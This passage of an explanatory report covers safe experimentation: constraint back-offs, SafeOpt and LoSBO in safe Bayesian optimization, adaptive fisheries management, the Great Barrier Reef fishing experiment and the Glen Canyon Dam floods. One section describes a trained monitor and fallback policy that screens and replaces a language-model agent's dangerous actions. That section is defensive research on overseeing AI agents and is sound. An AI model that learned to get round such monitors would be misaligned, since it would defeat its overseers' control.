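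Gamble and Gao hoped the technology would spread to other industries. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the evidence from the two buildings as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the controller may have relied on prediction alone. Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, write that their core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. The safeguards would be much the same whether the data-centre controller used reinforcement learning or only prediction.

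### How much room an experiment needs

Luo's software kept a margin of one standard deviation from its limits, which made violations less likely but could not rule them out. *Constraint Back-Offs for Safe, Sufficient Excitation* (Bunin, 2016) works out how large the margin must be to rule them out.

Write the limit as g(u) ≤ 0, where u stands for the settings. If the air entering the servers must not exceed 27 degrees, then g(u) is the air temperature minus 27. Suppose that g changes by at most κ for each unit of movement in the settings, and that no perturbation moves further than δ from the reference condition u*. Then for every perturbation,

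g(u) ≤ g(u*) + κδ.

If the engineer keeps g(u*) at or below −κδ, the right-hand side can't exceed zero, so no perturbation can break the limit. Engineers call the margin κδ a back-off.

Suppose making the chilled water one degree warmer warms the air by at most 0.8 degrees, and the engineer wants to try water up to two degrees warmer or cooler. The back-off is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 degrees. To stay at or below 27 degrees in even the warmest trial, the air must be no warmer than 27 − 1.6 = 25.4 degrees at the reference condition.

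With several settings, the back-off becomes δ × √(κ₁² + κ₂² + …). Suppose the engineer also varies the fans, and slowing them by one step warms the air by at most 0.6 degrees. The square root is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so the back-off is 2 degrees and the reference air temperature can be at most 25. This covers every combination within a circle of radius 2, but not the corners of the square that Box's method would use. At one corner, the water is two degrees warmer and the fans are two steps slower, which could warm the air by 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8 degrees. The engineer would therefore have to shrink the square or increase the back-off.

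Back-offs also change how step size affects an experiment's total loss. On a smooth hill, step size makes no difference to the total. But the cheapest way to run a cooling plant is often right at the limit, and the back-off keeps the plant away from it by a distance proportional to the step. Halving the step halves the daily loss but requires four times as many days, so the total loss doubles. A team that plans to stop experimenting eventually should therefore prefer larger steps, as long as it trusts its value of κ. If the experiment never stops, smaller steps are better because they reduce the daily loss.

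According to SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, constantly perturbing a process can also be expensive and wear out machinery, and the resulting swings in sensor readings make dangerous faults harder to spot. Its researchers are working on software that perturbs a process only when the likely gain outweighs the drawbacks.

### Evolutionary Operation with limits

Bunin used the back-off to build a version of Evolutionary Operation that tries to stay on the safe side of every limit. The engineer starts from a reference condition that is known to be safe, along with the trial points around it, and then repeats a cycle:

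1. Move each setting up by δ and then down by δ, leaving the others alone. Six settings need 12 trials, compared with 64 for all the combinations of high and low.
2. Fit a straight line to the results, to estimate how steeply the objective and each safety measurement change with each setting.
3. Turn each safety slope into a cautious value of κ by adding six standard errors. Three allow for noise, and three allow for the slope being steeper around the next reference condition.
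4. Move to the most promising point tested, provided that its safety readings leave the full back-off even after adding three standard deviations of noise. If no point qualifies, stay put and run another cycle.

Near a limit, the method also gives some weight to moving away from it. Otherwise the search can move straight toward the limit in ever smaller steps and stall there, even though better settings lie further along the limit.

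Bunin tested the method on three simulated problems, each with two settings: maximizing a chemical plant's profit without producing too much of a noxious by-product, shortening a polystyrene batch while keeping the molecules heavy enough, and increasing a continuous reactor's output under two limits. The method never broke a limit. When Bunin repeated the first problem without the back-off, the search still got close to the best settings but repeatedly broke the limit on the way.

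This caution made the method stop well short of the best settings on the continuous reactor, where it could find no further improvement that left enough margin. Smaller steps alone would not have solved this. When only one setting is adjusted, the allowance for noise in the slope adds about 4.2 standard deviations to the margin whatever the step size, and the allowance for noise in the reading adds another three. For a thermometer with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, that is about 0.7 degrees of extra margin. Bunin got close to the optimum in all three problems only by reducing the step size and the noise together.

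The theorem about back-offs is exact, but this method relies on an estimate of κ, which can be wrong. Bunin writes that another of his programs, which estimates κ from prior knowledge and data, still occasionally breaks limits. Three simulations without a violation are encouraging but far too few to establish a low failure rate.

### SafeOpt

Bunin's method discards most of its measurements each time it changes settings. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that keeps all its measurements and uses them to map which settings are safe. One intended use was choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting could cause pain.

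The aim is to find the setting x with the highest response f(x) without ever trying one whose response is below a threshold h. In the earlier reactor example, the yield has a local peak of 80 tonnes a day at 156 degrees and is higher still at 180. Suppose it must never fall below 72. SafeOpt starts without any of these yields, but with at least one setting that people already know is safe, in this case 150 degrees.

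After each trial, SafeOpt updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results. The model predicts a yield μ with uncertainty σ for every setting. SafeOpt uses these to calculate a confidence interval, μ ± βσ, where β controls how cautious SafeOpt is. The interval is narrow near settings SafeOpt has tried and wide far from them.

SafeOpt then calculates how far the temperature can safely move. This requires the steepest possible slope, L, which is 1.5 tonnes per degree in this example. If the lower end of the interval at 150 degrees is 75 tonnes, the yield can't fall below 72 within (75 − 72)/1.5 = 2 degrees of that setting, so any temperature from 148 to 152 degrees is safe to try. If trials at 152 then raise the lower end of the interval there to 76.5, the safe range extends another three degrees, to 155.

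SafeOpt considers only two kinds of safe setting for its next trial. The first kind might be the best, because the upper end of its interval is at least as high as the lower end of every other safe setting's interval. The second kind might extend the safe range if its response is high. Among all these settings, SafeOpt tries the one with the widest interval, where the response is most uncertain.

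In this reactor, SafeOpt should find the peak at 156 degrees but will never find the better one at 180, because the yield drops to 70 tonnes in between. Sui and colleagues therefore prove only that, with a probability the user chooses, SafeOpt gets as close as the user likes to the best setting reachable through safe ones, without making an unsafe trial.

The proof needs a safe starting point, a correct limit on the slope, a limit on the size of the noise, and a known limit on the "norm" of f, a number that describes how complicated the response curve is. It also assumes that the curve stays the same. SafeOpt only adds settings to its safe range, so it would still treat a setting it approved in April as safe in August. In a cooling plant, that setting might no longer be safe. Luo and colleagues found that chillers lose capacity as dirt and minerals build up, and that thermometers drift.

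### When the confidence bounds are wrong

SafeOpt is guaranteed to be safe only if its confidence intervals contain the true response. The original formula makes them so wide that the algorithm may never leave its starting point. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every practical use of SafeOpt they knew of had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee.

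To see whether this mattered, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial curve with a single setting. They also tried newer formulas that give narrower intervals but remain mathematically valid.

| How SafeOpt set its confidence intervals | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, norm set to a quarter of its true value | 1,338 |
| Valid formula, correct norm | 0 |

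The target failure rate with the valid formula was at most 1%. The exact numbers apply to only one curve, and results on other curves could be much better or worse. But the problem was easy, with one setting and well-behaved noise, so a real plant would not obviously be safer.

The middle row is the most worrying. An engineer can use the valid formula and still fail by guessing the norm wrongly, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to work it out from what engineers normally know about a process. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem, because the intervals become so wide that the search gets stuck, and because nobody has much sense of what would count as high.

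Their repair, LoSBO, takes the statistical model out of the safety decision. If a trial gives a reading y that can be wrong by at most E, then a setting at distance d from that trial's setting is safe as long as y − E − L·d ≥ h. With a reading of 76 tonnes at 150 degrees and a possible error of 1 tonne, the reactor can again move (76 − 1 − 72)/1.5 = 2 degrees. If the error could be as large as 4 tonnes, it could not move at all. The model still helps to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad model can only waste time. If L and E are right, safety is guaranteed with certainty rather than with high probability. Fiedler and colleagues give up the proof that the search will find the best reachable setting, although LoSBO did well in their simulations.

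Ten years earlier, Bunin and colleagues had proposed nearly the same rule for experiments on real plants, using a known limit on the slope to decide how far the next trial could safely move. Finding that limit is still difficult. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest using physics or detailed simulations and leave engineers to judge each case. Trials on the plant can't safely supply the first estimate, because those trials would already need to be safe. Bunin's method avoids this problem by assuming that the first round of trials is safe.

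### What the guarantees require

All of these methods need a limit that somebody can measure, such as temperature or purity. A patient's comfort also works if the patient can report it before any lasting harm occurs. A harm that appears months after a trial doesn't work, because the search will have gone on to other trials by then.

They also need the response to change at a limited rate. If a reaction can run away within a fraction of a degree, the correct value of L is very large and the safe range hardly grows. An engineer who doesn't know about the runaway will choose a smaller L, and the resulting guarantee will be false.

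Finally, these methods work best with few settings. SafeOpt checks every point on a grid, and a grid with ten values for each of Luo's 12 settings would have a trillion points. Fiedler and colleagues offer a variant of LoSBO that avoids the grid, but it is suited only to a moderate number of settings. Other methods weaken the safety guarantee. The method in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) can treat a combination of settings as safe when the optimistic end of its interval is acceptable, which SafeOpt does not allow. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) drops the assumptions about how the safety measurement behaves, but guarantees only that violations stay within a rate the user chooses, which is low but not zero.

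Whether a low violation rate is good enough depends on how much harm a violation does and how often the software acts. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a violation rate of 1% would mean about three violations a day. That might be acceptable if a violation leaves a shop slightly too warm, but not if it could make a reactor explode.

### Guardrails for language-model agents

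An AI agent built on a language model fits these requirements badly. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two messages, and changing one word of a command can turn a harmless action into a disastrous one. Updates to the model's weights are no easier to bound, because there are billions of weights and nobody knows how steeply the model's behaviour changes with each one.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) borrows a different idea from control engineering, the safety filter. A monitor checks each action before the agent takes it, and a fallback policy substitutes another action if the first is too dangerous. Most existing guardrails for language models can only block an action. Pandya and colleagues point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle.

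Their monitor estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it takes the action and then does everything it can to stay safe. Suppose a shopping agent must keep at least $1,000 in its user's account, which holds $1,200 and has no money coming in. A $150 purchase would leave $50 to spare. But if the purchase also commits the user to paying $30 a month for three months, the balance would end up $40 below the limit whatever the agent does next. The monitor should reject the purchase now, while there is still a safe alternative, even though the account wouldn't cross the limit for two months.

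The researchers trained the monitor and the fallback policy together by reinforcement learning and tested them in simulations of driving, online shopping and advising a human driver. They report that the monitor detected danger more reliably than guardrails trained to classify text, and that replacing dangerous actions gave a better balance of safety and performance than blocking them. The same guardrail worked with different language models, without access to their weights.

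In theory, a perfect monitor and fallback policy would keep the agent safe whenever safety was still possible. The trained versions only approximate them, and they learned from simulated crashes and bankruptcies that may differ from real ones. Trane's engineers could return a building to the rules that had controlled it before. A language-model agent usually has no existing controller to return to, so its fallback may be as new and untested as the agent.

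## Fisheries: why most planned experiments were never run

Engineers at a chemical plant get a new reading every day, but fishery managers may get only one a year. The fish are out of sight, the weather affects the results, and a stock damaged by mistake may take many years to recover. Managers still have to decide every season how much fishing to allow, usually without knowing how the stock will respond.

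In the 1970s the ecologist C. S. Holling and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters proposed making such decisions in a way that would also show how the resource responds, which they called adaptive management. Holling edited a book about it in 1978, and Walters described the methods in detail in another in 1986. Many agencies adopted the term, but few ran the experiments it was supposed to involve.

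### From rival models to an experiment

Adaptive management differs from trial and error because people write down their predictions before they act. It has four steps:

1. State rival models. Scientists, managers and users of the resource turn their competing explanations into models that make predictions, and discard any that don't fit the record.
2. Find the uncertainty that matters. A disagreement between models matters only if they recommend different actions.
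3. Design a contrast. Managers choose actions for which the models predict clearly different results, and leave some areas unchanged for comparison.
4. Monitor and revise. Managers compare the results with the predictions, change the policy if necessary, and repeat the process.

Modelling can settle some disagreements before any experiment is run. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) describes a model of the Kootenai River, where young sturgeon stopped appearing after engineers built the Libby Dam. In the model, a loss of backwater habitat would have started the decline many years earlier than it began, and a loss of nutrients would have started it several years later. Lower summer flows fitted the dates, so managers had no need to fertilise the river to help the sturgeon.

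More often, several models fit the record equally well. In the Great Lakes, fishing and the number of parasitic sea lampreys increased sharply at about the same time, and the lake trout collapsed. The record has no period in which fishing increased without lampreys, or lampreys without fishing, so even a more detailed model can't show how much each contributed.

### Two models of a salmon run

Suppose 3 million salmon return to a river each year. The fleet catches 2 million, the other 1 million spawn, and their offspring return four years later. In some past years fewer fish spawned, but each spawner still produced about three returning fish. Scientists propose two models:

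- **Full river.** Each spawner produces three returning fish, up to a limit of 1 million spawners. Beyond that, the spawning beds are full and extra spawners add nothing.
- **Empty river.** Each spawner produces three returning fish, up to a limit of 3 million spawners. Most of the beds are empty because of past fishing.

No more than 1 million fish have spawned in any recorded year, so the models make identical predictions for every past year. Collecting more data under the present rules will never show which model is right. If the river is full, the present catch of 2 million is the best possible, but if it has room for more spawning fish, the fleet should let 3 million spawn. Then 9 million would return each year, and the fleet could catch 6 million of them.

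Managers could find out which model is right by letting 2 million fish spawn. The full-river model predicts that 3 million will return, and the empty-river model predicts 6 million. If returns vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.2 million, this difference of 3 million exceeds two standard errors after one year. A more cautious trial with 1.2 million spawners would produce a difference of only 0.6 million, which would take (2 × 1.2/0.6)² = 16 years to reach two standard errors. Small steps are therefore often useless in a fishery, although they suit a factory that can measure its output daily.

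Ocean conditions can stay good or bad for several years, so managers should repeat the larger trial for perhaps four years and compare the river with a similar one where fishing hasn't changed. The fleet gives up 1 million fish a year, or 4 million over the trial. If the river is full, the fleet never gets them back. If it is empty, the fleet can catch an extra 1 million fish a year in years five to eight, which makes up the loss, and an extra 4 million a year after that.

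Suppose the managers think there is a one-in-four chance that the river is empty. Ignoring chance variation, their expected gain by the end of year N, in millions of fish, is

0.25 × 4(N − 8) − 0.75 × 4 = N − 11,

for any N of at least 8. On average, the trial pays for itself after 11 years.

This example favours experimenting because the catch might triple. Walters notes that real experiments seldom look worthwhile under the usual economic rules, which reduce the value of a benefit by 3% or more for each year of delay. Some of the people who accepted smaller catches during the trial may also have left the industry before any benefit arrived.

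Walters and Hilborn recommended a similar experiment in 1976 for sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River. Government biologists instead proposed increasing the number of spawners at only one or a few sites, which would have disturbed the fishery much less. Walters and Hilborn thought this could be misleading, because salmon might return to abandoned spawning grounds only if the whole run became much larger. They had seen how much such a return could matter with pink salmon, which a landslide early in the twentieth century had nearly eliminated from the upper Fraser. A few thousand reappeared in one tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper river.

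Some experiments are too dangerous to run. To learn whether fishing or the environment makes the Pacific halibut stock rise and fall, managers would have to allow heavy fishing to continue while the stock was falling. Walters, who usually argues for experiments, cites this as one that would be too costly or risky.

### Active and passive learning

Letting 2 million salmon spawn would be active adaptive management, in which managers choose an action partly to learn from it, even if another action would produce a better catch this year. In passive adaptive management, they follow the best current model and revise it as results come in.

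A passive manager who believed the river was full would keep letting 1 million fish spawn. Each year's return would match the model, and the manager would become more confident in it without testing it. The manager might still learn the truth by luck, for example if a strike kept the boats in port and 2 million fish got upstream.

Richardson, Mill and colleagues note in *A systematic review of adaptive wildlife management* (2020) that managers often choose passive management because they can't try several actions at once, can't spare the extra time, or won't knowingly use an inferior method. The researchers think passive management usually works better than management with no adaptive element, but warn that managers may misidentify the cause of a change.

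### Opening closed reefs to fishing

Australian researchers ran one of the few large experiments, the Effects of Line Fishing experiment on the Great Barrier Reef. Some reefs there had been closed to fishing for over a decade, and the main species fished in the area, coral trout and red throat emperor, were generally more plentiful on those reefs than on open ones. But nobody had counted the fish before the closures, so the closed reefs might simply have been better habitat.

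The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority (GBRMPA) commissioned *Design of a Large Scale Experiment for Measuring Effects of Fishing* (Walters and Sainsbury 1990), which recommended studying at least eight clusters of five or more reefs for at least ten years, at a cost of 0.71 to 2.1 million dollars a year. On the reefs open to fishing, boats would remove at least 60% of the target fish each year, and the researchers would add deliberate fishing if necessary. The plan also covered trawling between the reefs. Walters and Sainsbury assumed that politics would rule out closing more than one or two reefs near any coastal community.

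The experiment that went ahead was smaller. Mapstone, Davies and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef*, describe 24 reefs in four clusters, spread over about half the length of the Great Barrier Reef. It covered only line fishing. Each cluster had six reefs:

| Number of reefs | Status before the experiment | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Closed to fishing | Stayed closed, as controls |
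| 2 | Closed to fishing | Opened for one year, then closed again |
| 2 | Open to fishing | Extra fishing encouraged for one year, then closed for five years |

In each cluster, one reef of each treated pair began its year of fishing in March 1997 and the other in March 1999. Repeating the treatments in a different year reduced the chance that unusual conditions would decide the result. Every spring, divers counted fish on all 24 reefs and commercial fishers caught samples using standard lines, hooks and bait.

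Getting permission took longer than either round of fishing. Researchers first proposed the experiment in 1988, but the work on line fishing had no institution to lead it until a reef research centre was founded in 1993. The organisers spent 1995 and 1996 consulting the public, and sent out more than 4,000 pamphlets to ask which reefs to use. Some conservation groups objected to opening protected reefs, and some fishers objected to closing others. According to Walters, environmental groups argued that computer models could be used instead to measure the effects of fishing. The main fishing organisations and several conservation bodies supported the plan, but the park authority had no power to change the status of the reefs as the plan required. The federal parliament had to amend the park's zoning plans, which it did in November 1996. After the first round, the organisers delayed the second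 by a year, partly so that an international panel could decide whether it should go ahead.

### What happened on the reefs

On average, catch rates of legal-sized coral trout on the newly opened reefs fell within a year to about the level on reefs that people had fished for decades. This is strong evidence that fishing had caused the earlier difference in catch rates and that the closures had protected the fish. Catch rates partly recovered in the first year after the reefs closed again.

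Catch rates also fell on the control reefs, though by less. A large cyclone and the start of an El Niño coincided with the first round of fishing, and water temperatures then dropped unusually early and sharply. Mapstone and colleagues could not establish whether these events caused the decline. Without the control reefs, they might have attributed the whole decline to fishing.

The experiment did not work as planned around Lizard Island, in the north, where it had little or no effect because fishers mostly stayed in their usual areas. In the first two weeks after a closed reef near the island opened to fishing in 1997, observers counted only three boats, which took 12 kilograms of coral trout. At Storm Cay, in the south, at least 14 boats took 2,587 kilograms.

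The researchers also had little success in persuading people to fish harder on reefs that were already open. Fishers had no reason to stay on a reef as its catches fell, and helping managers learn was not enough of an incentive. The organisers had dropped the idea of paying them because fishers thought subsidised fishing would be too unlike normal fishing to be informative, and because the subsidies would have been too expensive. Unlike a plant engineer, who can raise the temperature directly, the reef researchers had to persuade independent businesses to make the change they wanted to study.

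Results for the years up to 2000 showed no consistent effect on the species that coral trout eat. The experiment was due to run until June 2006.

Mapstone and colleagues also simulated coral trout on nearly 4,000 reefs to compare policies against objectives chosen by fishers, conservationists and officials. Catch rates depended mainly on the total amount of fishing, while the size of the breeding stock depended mainly on the area closed to fishing. In July 2004, the park authority increased the closed area from 5% to 33% of the park, according to eAtlas' *Line fishing in the Great Barrier Reef*. That decision came from a separate programme to protect biodiversity, so it is not good evidence that the experiment changed policy. But the results support the closures, and GBRMPA's *Coral trout* still reports more, larger and older coral trout on closed reefs than on open ones.

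### How often experiments went ahead

Walters wrote in 1997 that he had taken part in 25 adaptive-management planning exercises over 20 years. Seven had led to a large experiment, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases nobody could find a practical experiment to run. The remaining 16 had either ended without a visible result or become stuck in endless work on the models.

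The wider record was no better ten years later. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) counted more than 100 attempts to use adaptive management, most of which never produced an experimental programme. The few that did had serious monitoring problems. Walters traced most of the failures to three causes: agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring, decision makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and nobody would do all the hard work of leading a complicated programme.

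Reviews of published work also found that the term "adaptive management" was used more often than the method. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013) started with 1,336 articles, of which only 61 explicitly claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data.

Richardson and colleagues searched 3,992 articles and found 56 separate studies that reported using adaptive management for vertebrates. Only four were about invasive species, which were the review's particular interest. Of the 56 studies, 94% had a regular monitoring programme and 90% had clear objectives. But only 44% used models or other analysis to forecast results and represent uncertainty, so many managers had no prediction to test against the data they collected. Only 25% used the monitoring data to improve their forecasts.

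These counts don't give a single failure rate. Walters counted attempts, including plans that led nowhere, while the reviews counted publications, which leave out many failed plans and perhaps some routine successes. Well-known exceptions include the experimental floods at Glen Canyon Dam, which a standing committee oversees, and the yearly American duck-hunting rules, which managers set using competing models.

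### Why so many plans failed

One explanation is that the models and monitoring were not good enough. A river model may have to calculate water flow hour by hour and fish numbers over decades. Modellers predict how many young fish each adult produces by multiplying the number of eggs by the survival rate at each later stage, so doubling any one rate by mistake doubles the prediction. Walters saw agencies respond to these problems by paying for ever more detailed models. At one workshop, an official called the simple models "toy models" and expected "real models" to replace them. But a more detailed model also has more numbers to estimate, often from the same poor data.

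Poor monitoring can ruin an experiment that is under way, but many agencies never started one. Walters thinks delay is often a rational choice for an official. A large policy change brings immediate protests and may fail in public. If the official waits, there is time for more research, the problem sometimes corrects itself, and someone else may soon have to make the decision. The supervisors who resisted factory experiments had similar incentives.

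Officials may also think that admitting uncertainty will weaken their position. Walters writes that fisheries scientists routinely present their estimates with more confidence than the data justify, because they expect the industry to demand a catch based on the highest figure in any range. Scientists who depend on funding for detailed research may see a large field experiment as competition for that funding. Conservationists can disagree too, because some endangered species have thrived in habitats that dams created, and restoring natural floods could harm them.

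Dam operators on the Columbia River released more water in spring to help young salmon reach the sea faster, which cost over $40 million a year in lost electricity. The releases weren't designed as an experiment, and hatcheries, habitats and survival at sea were changing at the same time, so nobody could isolate the effect of the extra water. Walters suggested alternating high and normal flows in two-year blocks. Managers would have learned more and lost less electricity.

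Johnson and Pine extend the institutional explanation in *Governing for Learning*, arguing that agencies which reward caution and consistency gradually fill their senior posts with cautious people, who are badly suited to running experiments. They want agencies to reward managers for changing course when the evidence requires it, to record each decision and the reasons for it, and to employ a trained analyst to keep the process moving. Their article contains no new data, and Walters has an obvious reason to blame institutions rather than a method he helped invent. But their account explains why agencies also passed up experiments that were cheaper than their existing policies, which technical problems don't explain.

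*Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023) counted the obstacles described in 65 papers. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% concerned the management process itself, 14% laws and institutions, and 13% the ecosystem. The small share for laws and institutions is weak evidence against the institutional explanation, because "process" included lack of money, poor leadership and an agency's internal culture, all of which Walters or Johnson and Pine would call institutional. The figures also show how often papers mentioned each obstacle, not how many programmes it stopped.

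Another possibility is that people tried adaptive management on problems it could never have solved. Johnson and Pine recommend screening each problem first and using another method unless the manager has the legal authority to act, the same kind of decision will come up again, the people affected can agree on measurable objectives, scientists can build plausible models and monitor the results, and the policy can be changed later. Catch limits often pass this test because managers set them repeatedly, whereas a decision to build a dam may come up only once.

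Using adaptive management on unsuitable problems probably explains some of the failures, but this explanation overlaps with the institutional one. Walters found that the experiments under way mostly had one lead agency and a few dedicated people, while planning had stalled in places such as the Everglades, where several agencies shared responsibility. Johnson and Pine would count divided control as a reason not to choose adaptive management at all. If someone could have given a single agency enough authority, the Everglades was a suitable problem with unsuitable institutions. Otherwise, it was an unsuitable problem.

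### What partial learning can achieve

A programme that leaves out some steps may still improve management. Richardson and colleagues found 16 studies that set objectives and changed management in response to monitoring. Half met their objectives and another quarter partly met them. But successful programmes are more likely to be published, and the review did not compare the 16 with similar programmes without adaptive management. These figures therefore don't measure how much the adaptive part helped.

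The removal of American mink from north-east Scotland better shows how passive learning can work. Every six months, the organisers analysed their monitoring data and used the results to decide where to put traps, so they caught more mink for the same effort. They didn't model the mink population, so they learned less about how trapping affected its size. But they could still improve the trapping, because traps in many different places already provided the comparisons they needed.

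European goose management has also made progress without a large experiment. Countries that share migratory geese meet annually, pool their counts and use population models to agree on hunting quotas. Månsson and colleagues report that the number of pink-footed geese is approaching the agreed target. The barnacle goose has been harder to manage. Legal protection helped it recover from near rarity to become Europe's most abundant goose, but it also now prevents managers from setting a target to reduce its numbers, and learning more about the goose would not change that.

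## Glen Canyon Dam: experimental floods under a standing committee

Since 1996, managers at Glen Canyon Dam in northern Arizona have sent nine artificial floods down the Grand Canyon to test whether floods can rebuild its beaches. Most agencies only planned large experiments of this kind.

Before the dam, the Colorado River carried large amounts of sand through the canyon, and spring floods left some of it along the banks. Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, began filling in 1963 and traps the sand from upstream. *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management* (Topping, Grams and colleagues, 2026) puts the remaining supply at less than 5% of the pre-dam supply. Most of it comes from the Paria and the Little Colorado, two tributaries below the dam. Ordinary dam releases carry sand away, and by the early 1970s people had noticed the beaches eroding. Rafters camp on these beaches, fish use the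 still water behind them, and sand blown off them helps preserve archaeological sites.

The dam has to keep supplying water and electricity during an experiment. A flood doesn't change how much water leaves the reservoir in a year, because managers release less at other times. But the turbines can't take the whole flow, so some of the water bypasses them through the outlet works, pipes about 100 feet lower down, and generates no electricity.

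### What the early floods taught

A flood lifts sand off the riverbed and drops it in eddies near the banks, where the current is slower. When the water falls, the new sandbars stand above the ordinary waterline. Rob Billerbeck of the National Park Service told KJZZ (2016) that the 1996 flood was only a partial success, because its planners had thought a high flow would be enough by itself.

The flood wasn't enough because there was too little sand on the riverbed. Few tributary floods had brought in new sand, and fairly high dam releases over the previous year had carried away much of the old sand. The flood therefore took sand from the lower parts of existing bars. At two bars where the sand on the riverbed was coarse, it left only a tenth of the volume above the ordinary waterline. Scientists then reviewed the river's sediment records and found that tributary sand did not build up from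 year to year at moderate or high releases, contrary to what planners had assumed. In 2002 they recommended holding the next flood soon after the Paria River had delivered a large load of sand.

Managers tried this in 2004, and the sandbars in the first 30 miles or so grew. Farther downstream there was too little sand, and the scientists concluded that no single flood could restore every bar. Tributaries had delivered more sand before the 2008 flood, which released about 41,500 cubic feet per second for 60 hours (U.S. Geological Survey, 2008). *Sandbar response in Marble and Grand Canyons, Arizona* reports that nearly every sandbar scientists measured grew, though erosion was more common close to the dam. A month after the flood, the area of still backwater available to fish was 30% larger than it had been a month before the flood.

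Ordinary releases erode the sandbars again, so the gains don't last without more floods, though they can last for most of a year. Floods took place in November 2012, 2013 and 2014, and scientists surveyed the bars 11 months after each one. Over those three years, nine of 12 bars in Marble Canyon, the first 61 miles of the river below the Paria, gained high-elevation sand.

### A rule tied to the sand supply

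In 2012 the Department of the Interior, which owns the dam, turned these lessons into a standing rule. The Department of the Interior's *High-Flow Experiment Protocol for the Preferred Alternative* (2016) sets out a later version, which works in four steps:

1. Measure the new sand. Gauges track what the Paria delivers from July for an autumn flood and from December for a spring one. A model subtracts what the river has already carried out of Marble Canyon.
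2. Find the largest affordable flood. The model tries 16 sizes in order, from 45,000 cubic feet per second for 250 hours down to 31,500 for one hour. It stops at the first one for which new sand − sand lost to ordinary releases − sand lost to the flood is greater than zero.
3. Check everything else. Officials review the condition of fish, archaeological sites, power supplies and other resources, along with the concerns of local tribes.
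4. Recommend and decide. A technical team tries to agree on a recommendation, and the Secretary of the Interior makes the decision.

The condition in the second step is called a trigger, a measurement agreed in advance that brings an action up for consideration. It also works as a safety limit, because a flood that meets the condition should not use up sand that was there before the accounting period. Leaving sand from the Little Colorado out of the total adds a margin for the canyon farther downstream.

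Glen Canyon Dam AMP's *The 2023 Spring HFE*, a page on the programme's wiki, gives the Paria River's sand deliveries since July 2021 as about 3.2 million tonnes. About 2.6 million tonnes were still in Marble Canyon when managers planned the April 2023 flood. The flood peaked at 39,500 cubic feet per second, lasted three days and carried off roughly 0.9 million tonnes, leaving about 1.7 million.

Some experiments also have a condition for ending them, agreed in advance. Managers planned to release cold water in 2026 once the river 15 miles downstream had been warmer than 15.5 degrees for three days in a row, and to stop no later than 20 October. An experiment to help aquatic insects had a looser condition that let the technical team end it at any time if it saw unexpected harm.

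### Who advises and who decides

The Grand Canyon Protection Act of 1992 requires the Secretary of the Interior to operate the dam in a way that protects and improves the parkland downstream, within the existing laws on sharing the river's water. A standing committee, the Adaptive Management Work Group, advises on how to do this. Its charter, printed in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Work Group Meeting* (2026), gives seats to seven states, six tribes or tribal groups, Arizona's wildlife agency and the federal agency that sells the dam's power. Environmental groups, recreation and the buyers of the power have two representatives each. Four Interior agencies take part without a vote.

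The group can only advise. The Secretary appoints its members, and a regional director of the Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior agency that runs the dam, approves its agenda. The smaller technical team that recommends experiments includes federal agencies and the states, but not the environmental groups or the tribes, whom Interior consults separately. In May 2026 members of the work group asked for more openness about the team's discussions.

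A separate body, the Grand Canyon Monitoring and Research Center, does most of the measuring. It is part of the US Geological Survey, which neither runs the dam nor sells its power. Acoustic instruments measure suspended sand in real time, and crews survey the same sandbars year after year. Supporters and opponents of a flood can therefore argue from the same figures.

This separation has limits, because the Geological Survey is also part of Interior and its scientists help write the recommendations. But it has left them free to publish criticism. In February 2026 Topping and colleagues, most of whom work at the centre, showed the work group a slide about the years since 2017 that included the words "Not following the experimental design". They had no power to make anyone act on that judgement.

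### Who pays

When water bypasses the turbines, the Western Area Power Administration, which sells the dam's electricity, has to buy replacement power. It pays for this from the Basin Fund, which power sales help to fill, so a costly experiment leaves less money for the power system and increases the financial risk to its customers. People who raft or fish in the canyon share the benefits but don't help pay for the replacement power.

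Cold-water releases can last for months and are expensive. Replacement power cost $19 million in 2024 and $6.5 million in 2025, according to a Bureau of Reclamation (2026) meeting summary that was written by AI and marked as subject to errors. The estimate for 2026 was $24–25 million, more than twice the programme's annual budget for science and administration.

Managers have sometimes designed experiments to avoid losing power generation. In spring 2021 they tried a smaller pulse of about 20,000 cubic feet per second. Audubon, a conservation group, points out that normal operating rules allowed 25,000, and that managers chose the lower figure to maximize power generation.

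No group on the committee has a formal veto. But power buyers can cite the Basin Fund, biologists can cite an invasive fish, and engineers can cite a repair, and any of these can give the Secretary a reason to reject an experimental flood.

### Floods that didn't happen

From 2012 to 2016, the sand supply met the trigger five times and Interior ran four floods. The long-term plan it adopted in December 2016 described floods as "intended to occur frequently". From 2017 to 2025, the sand supply met the trigger five more times, but Interior ran only two floods.

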